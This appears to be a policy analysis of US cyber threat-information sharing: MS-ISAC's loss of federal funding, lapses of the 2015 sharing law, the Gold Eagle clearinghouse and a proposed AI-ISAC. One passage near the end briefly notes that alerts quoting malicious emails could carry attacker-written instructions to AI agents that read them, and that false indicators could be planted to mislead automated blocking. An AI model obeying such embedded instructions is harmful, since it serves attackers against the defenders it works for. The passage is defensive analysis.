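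Some members left because they could not afford to stay. Washington State had a budget deficit, and when it left, nearly 500 local bodies lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Connecticut found the money but is not sure it can keep paying. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price.

Many state budgets start on 1 July, so the centre hoped for new members over the summer. By early November, 16 states had statewide memberships, only one more than in June.

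Fees also cannot easily replace federal funding. If $10 million was about half the budget, the whole service cost about $20 million a year, or roughly $1,100 per member. Spread over 5,618 members, the same budget would be about $3,600 each. The centre has since cut staff and automated some work, so its costs are probably lower now, but analysing an attack costs almost as much when fewer people read the analysis. Each departure therefore raises the cost for the remaining members unless someone else covers the difference.

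The centre still gives free or discounted membership to 254 of its 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million. Gilligan would not say how long the subsidies would last.

CISA's case for ending the agreement is that MS-ISAC duplicated help the agency could give directly. The agency moved to a model of grants, free tools and direct assistance, according to *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Christine Serrano Glassner, a CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency regularly gives state and local governments threat intelligence, expertise and free tools. The Center for Internet Security responded to the cuts by saying that MS-ISAC provided services the federal government did not.

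Kentucky's decision suggests that some members could do without the centre. But CISA's argument would be stronger if the agency had kept its own capacity. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration has greatly shrunk CISA, and that many state and local officials are unsure how far they can rely on it. The federal government now lets state and local governments spend its cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, so federal money can still reach the centre, but only if they choose to spend it there. Senator Mark Warner's bill would restore direct funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (June 2026).

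Gilligan says the centre still gets "as good quality threat information as we have in the past". He has a reason to be optimistic because he needs to persuade members that the service is worth paying for, but the claim is plausible for widespread attacks. The centre's sensors and other data sources have declined only slightly, probably because the organisations that left had contributed little data.

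The claim is less plausible for attacks with few victims. Suppose all the victims of an attack were MS-ISAC members in 2025, 30 per cent of them still are, and one member in five (an invented figure) reports an attack or has a sensor that detects it. The table shows the chance that MS-ISAC hears about the attack.

| Number of victims | All victims are members | 30 per cent are members |
|---|---|---|
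| 3 | 49% | 17% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The centre would still almost certainly learn of an attack on 50 governments, but of an attack on ten only about half the time. If the former members contributed less data than the rest, as seems likely, the true loss is smaller than the table suggests.

Fewer organisations may also receive the warnings, though accounts differ. In February Kizzee announced a free programme, MS-ISAC Connect, that would give any government access to the centre's data, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). He said the details of the help for non-paying governments were still being worked out. In June Cybersecurity Dive reported that organisations lose access to the threat data when they leave. They may also find it harder to get affordable cyber insurance, because insurers consider ISAC membership.

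Nobody has published a comparison of attacks on governments that stayed and those that left. Such a comparison could mislead, because the governments that left tend to have less money and might have suffered more attacks even if they had stayed.

### A law on short extensions

Legislators gave the 2015 law a ten-year limit to make Congress debate it again, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Congress has instead revived or extended it three times in funding bills, without settling its future.

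| Dates | Legal protection | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force | The ten-year term ran out |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Congress extended the law to 30 January |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | The extension ran out |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Congress extended the law to 30 September |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, after a further extension in September | Due to expire |

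By 23 November Congress had not renewed the law beyond 11 December. Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the law does not protect anything new they share.

The effects of the lapses seem to have been small so far. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat data. In *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025), published before the first lapse, he expected a considerable blow to cybersecurity if Congress failed to renew the law. By October 2026 he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His later view is fairly good evidence because he still wants the law renewed and so has little reason to play down the damage. But companies that joined an alliance to share data are among the least likely to stop. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged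 new organisations from starting, and that harm is hard to count.

The lapses were also too short to be a good test. A company that expects Congress to restore the law within weeks may carry on as before, and might behave differently if it expected the protection to be gone for years.

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups wrote to Congress on 1 November to ask for a ten-year renewal of the law in the defence bill. They argued that AI makes attacks faster and that defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly enough. The letter includes no measure of how much sharing the law produces.

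A long renewal has broad support, including from the Trump administration, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants Congress to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's contacts with the companies under President Biden about posts on subjects such as the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work restricted free speech and said it had ended.

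Paul's amendment does not concern sharing technical data about attacks. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that has the same initials. A ten-year renewal would remove Paul's leverage, since Congress would not have to revisit the law during that time. Short extensions preserve that leverage, which may be why the law has survived through them.

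Peters has introduced two bills. One would extend the law unchanged, and the other would rename it and apply its protections retroactively to the first lapse. A bill that the House homeland security committee approved unanimously would also rename the law.

The House's defence bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate's version does not. If the negotiators leave it out, another funding bill could extend the law briefly, or the law could lapse a third time. The committee's leadership could change in January, and Peters is retiring. Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his ten-year extension, so a long renewal would have a better chance in 2027 if she became chair.

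### Gold Eagle

AI models are finding software flaws much faster than developers are fixing them, and many of the flaws have no CVE record yet. In Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for these flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director were to help. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July.

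The choice of the Treasury is unusual because CISA already coordinates the disclosure of flaws. Banks' fears about payments may explain it. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that such warnings helped draw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent into AI policy.

According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Gold Eagle is meant to take in reports of flaws and check that each is real and that nobody else is already working on it. A team of engineers from industry and government would then rank the flaws and work on fixes. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build the intake system. A second system would let participants exchange details securely. The Record calls it VINTS, probably by mistake, because its full name, the Vulnerability Information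 and Coordination Environment, is that of VINCE, a platform the institute already ran.

The ISAC process described above warns members about attacks that have already happened, while Gold Eagle is supposed to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks. If it works, it should reduce duplicate scanning and duplicate reports, which would help maintainers like curl's.

Gold Eagle cannot make a company fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). This may not matter much for open-source projects, which usually lack the time to fix flaws rather than the will. Anthropic had confirmed fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, so a clearinghouse that finds more flaws will help little unless it also supplies people to repair them. Gold Eagle's value depends heavily on the size of its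 engineering team, which the launch announcement did not give.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the administration left open about who takes part, which software the programme tests, and how long participants wait before telling everyone else about a flaw. It is also unclear whether a software company in the programme may warn its own customers.

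The most important of these questions is how long flaws stay secret, because participants would learn of dangerous flaws earlier than a small town or a foreign hospital. The NSA's role is another concern, because the agency also breaks into foreign computers and could benefit from a flaw that stays unpatched. A published disclosure deadline would address much of this worry.

Reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The 2015 law's limits on regulatory use should reduce that risk, but only while the law is in force, which is currently until 11 December. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. That seems fair, since a bank deciding whether to report a flaw has to consider lawsuits years from now.

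Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. To do this, Gold Eagle would have to publish or share its rankings. KEV already partly does this for flaws that attackers have used, so Gold Eagle would add most by ranking flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

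The programme also depends on AI companies that the government regulates in other ways. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. Officials expect Gold Eagle to use Mythos, among other models.

There is little public evidence yet about Gold Eagle's results. The White House said at the launch that it was already taking in and ranking flaws, but a useful assessment would require figures for how many it had received, how many were new, and how many it had helped to fix.

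A separate White House task force on AI has also taken up security. CISA's absence from it could hamper work with the operators of critical infrastructure, according to experts in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Many such operators already report to their sector's ISAC, so a new channel would give them another report to file during an attack unless the two were joined.

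### Sharing among AI companies

AI companies see attacks that no other sector sees, such as people using a model to write malware or plan a break-in. If one company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another with a competitor the same day. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI could let the first company share the attacker's email address, payment details or pattern of requests with the others.

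The Trump administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, promised to expand information sharing about AI threats, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* notes. The plan also proposed an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security, but more than a year later there is little public evidence that the centre has started work. Gold Eagle may have taken over part of its purpose, since both involve AI companies, but Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software and would not cover the misuse of AI models.

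In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats to and vulnerabilities in their models. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies share, how quickly they share it, or whether the shared information has ever stopped an attack.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, told Congress on 20 November that experts see uncertainty about liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. It also said that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the 2015 law predates generative AI. Long-term liability protection is one of its 16 policy options.

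Distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, may not count as cyber threats under a law written with hacking in mind. The attacker uses the service much as a customer does, only more heavily and perhaps through thousands of false accounts. A company that wrongly assumes the law applies could give customers' details to a competitor without legal protection. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. He suggests renewing the law unchanged for a few years to give legislators time to update it.

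Antitrust protection also matters more to AI companies than to most ISAC members. A few large competitors sell the leading models, and regulators would have good reason to scrutinize regular private meetings between them. The protection's narrow wording is useful because it lets the companies share details about attackers but not agree to delay a product.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report proposing that the government treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and give an AI-ISAC a clearer place alongside the ISACs for other sectors. Designation alone would not make competitors trust each other with information about their own failures.

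### What defenders and evaluators get

ISACs generally keep the data that only they have, such as who was attacked, how and when, among their staff or members. Their public advisories, like the ones that MS-ISAC and RH-ISAC published about React2Shell, mostly repeat facts from the CVE record and the vendor.

The stream of indicators is the useful part for an AI defender. An agent that watches a company's network can compare every connection with the latest list and block a match within seconds. This speed matters when attackers also use agents, like those that broke into the university servers in 11 minutes. A prompt alert might have protected the later victims of that attack, though not the first.

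Automatic blocking makes the ISAC's checks more important, because no person looks at an indicator before the agent acts on it. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 server addresses in a feed are wrong or out of date, every member whose agent relies on the feed will block the same 100 legitimate servers, one of which might belong to a hospital's laboratory. Attackers could also try to plant false indicators by reporting attacks that never happened. An alert may also quote a malicious email, which could expose an AI agent that reads the alert to instructions the attacker wrote for it.

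Small governments could benefit most from AI tools. In a 2024 survey, 80 per cent of local governments reported fewer than five dedicated security employees. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced a pilot in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm and prioritise flaws and help repair them. The pilot could provide rare evidence of how AI defence works outside a laboratory if the partners publish failures as well as successes. OpenAI sells the technology and the centre needs members, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing than their own.

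AI evaluators get much less information. A benchmark score can show how often a model exploits a software flaw, but estimating the harm also requires knowing how often real attacks start that way. In an invented example, a sector suffers 1,000 break-ins a year, and AI doubles the number that begin with a software flaw. The total would rise to 1,200 if 200 begin that way now, and to 1,500 if 500 do. An ISAC could probably estimate this share for its own members, but an evaluator has to guess. Jackson and colleagues' proposed method of linking benchmark scores to likely damage needs this kind of evidence.

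ISACs have good reasons to keep their records closed. Members report because they expect confidentiality, and attackers could use a public list of indicators to learn which of their servers defenders had found. The 2015 law protects sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, but it is uncertain whether that covers giving data to a researcher who wants to build a test.

Some information would be fairly safe to release. An ISAC could publish quarterly counts of attacks by method without naming anyone, if it combined categories with very few victims. Indicators also become less useful as attackers change servers, so a year-old list would help researchers but be of little use to criminals. For more sensitive records, an ISAC could let researchers submit an analysis and get back only the totals, which software from CAISI's partner OpenMined is meant to allow.

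Such data could also show whether the warnings help an AI defender. Wei and colleagues gave patching agents the same flaws with and without the CVE details, and an ISAC could run a similar test on old attacks. One copy of an agent would get the network logs and the alerts members received at the time, and another would get only the logs. The ISAC's records would show which members the attackers had reached, so the ISAC could count how many intrusions each copy caught and how many false alarms each raised.
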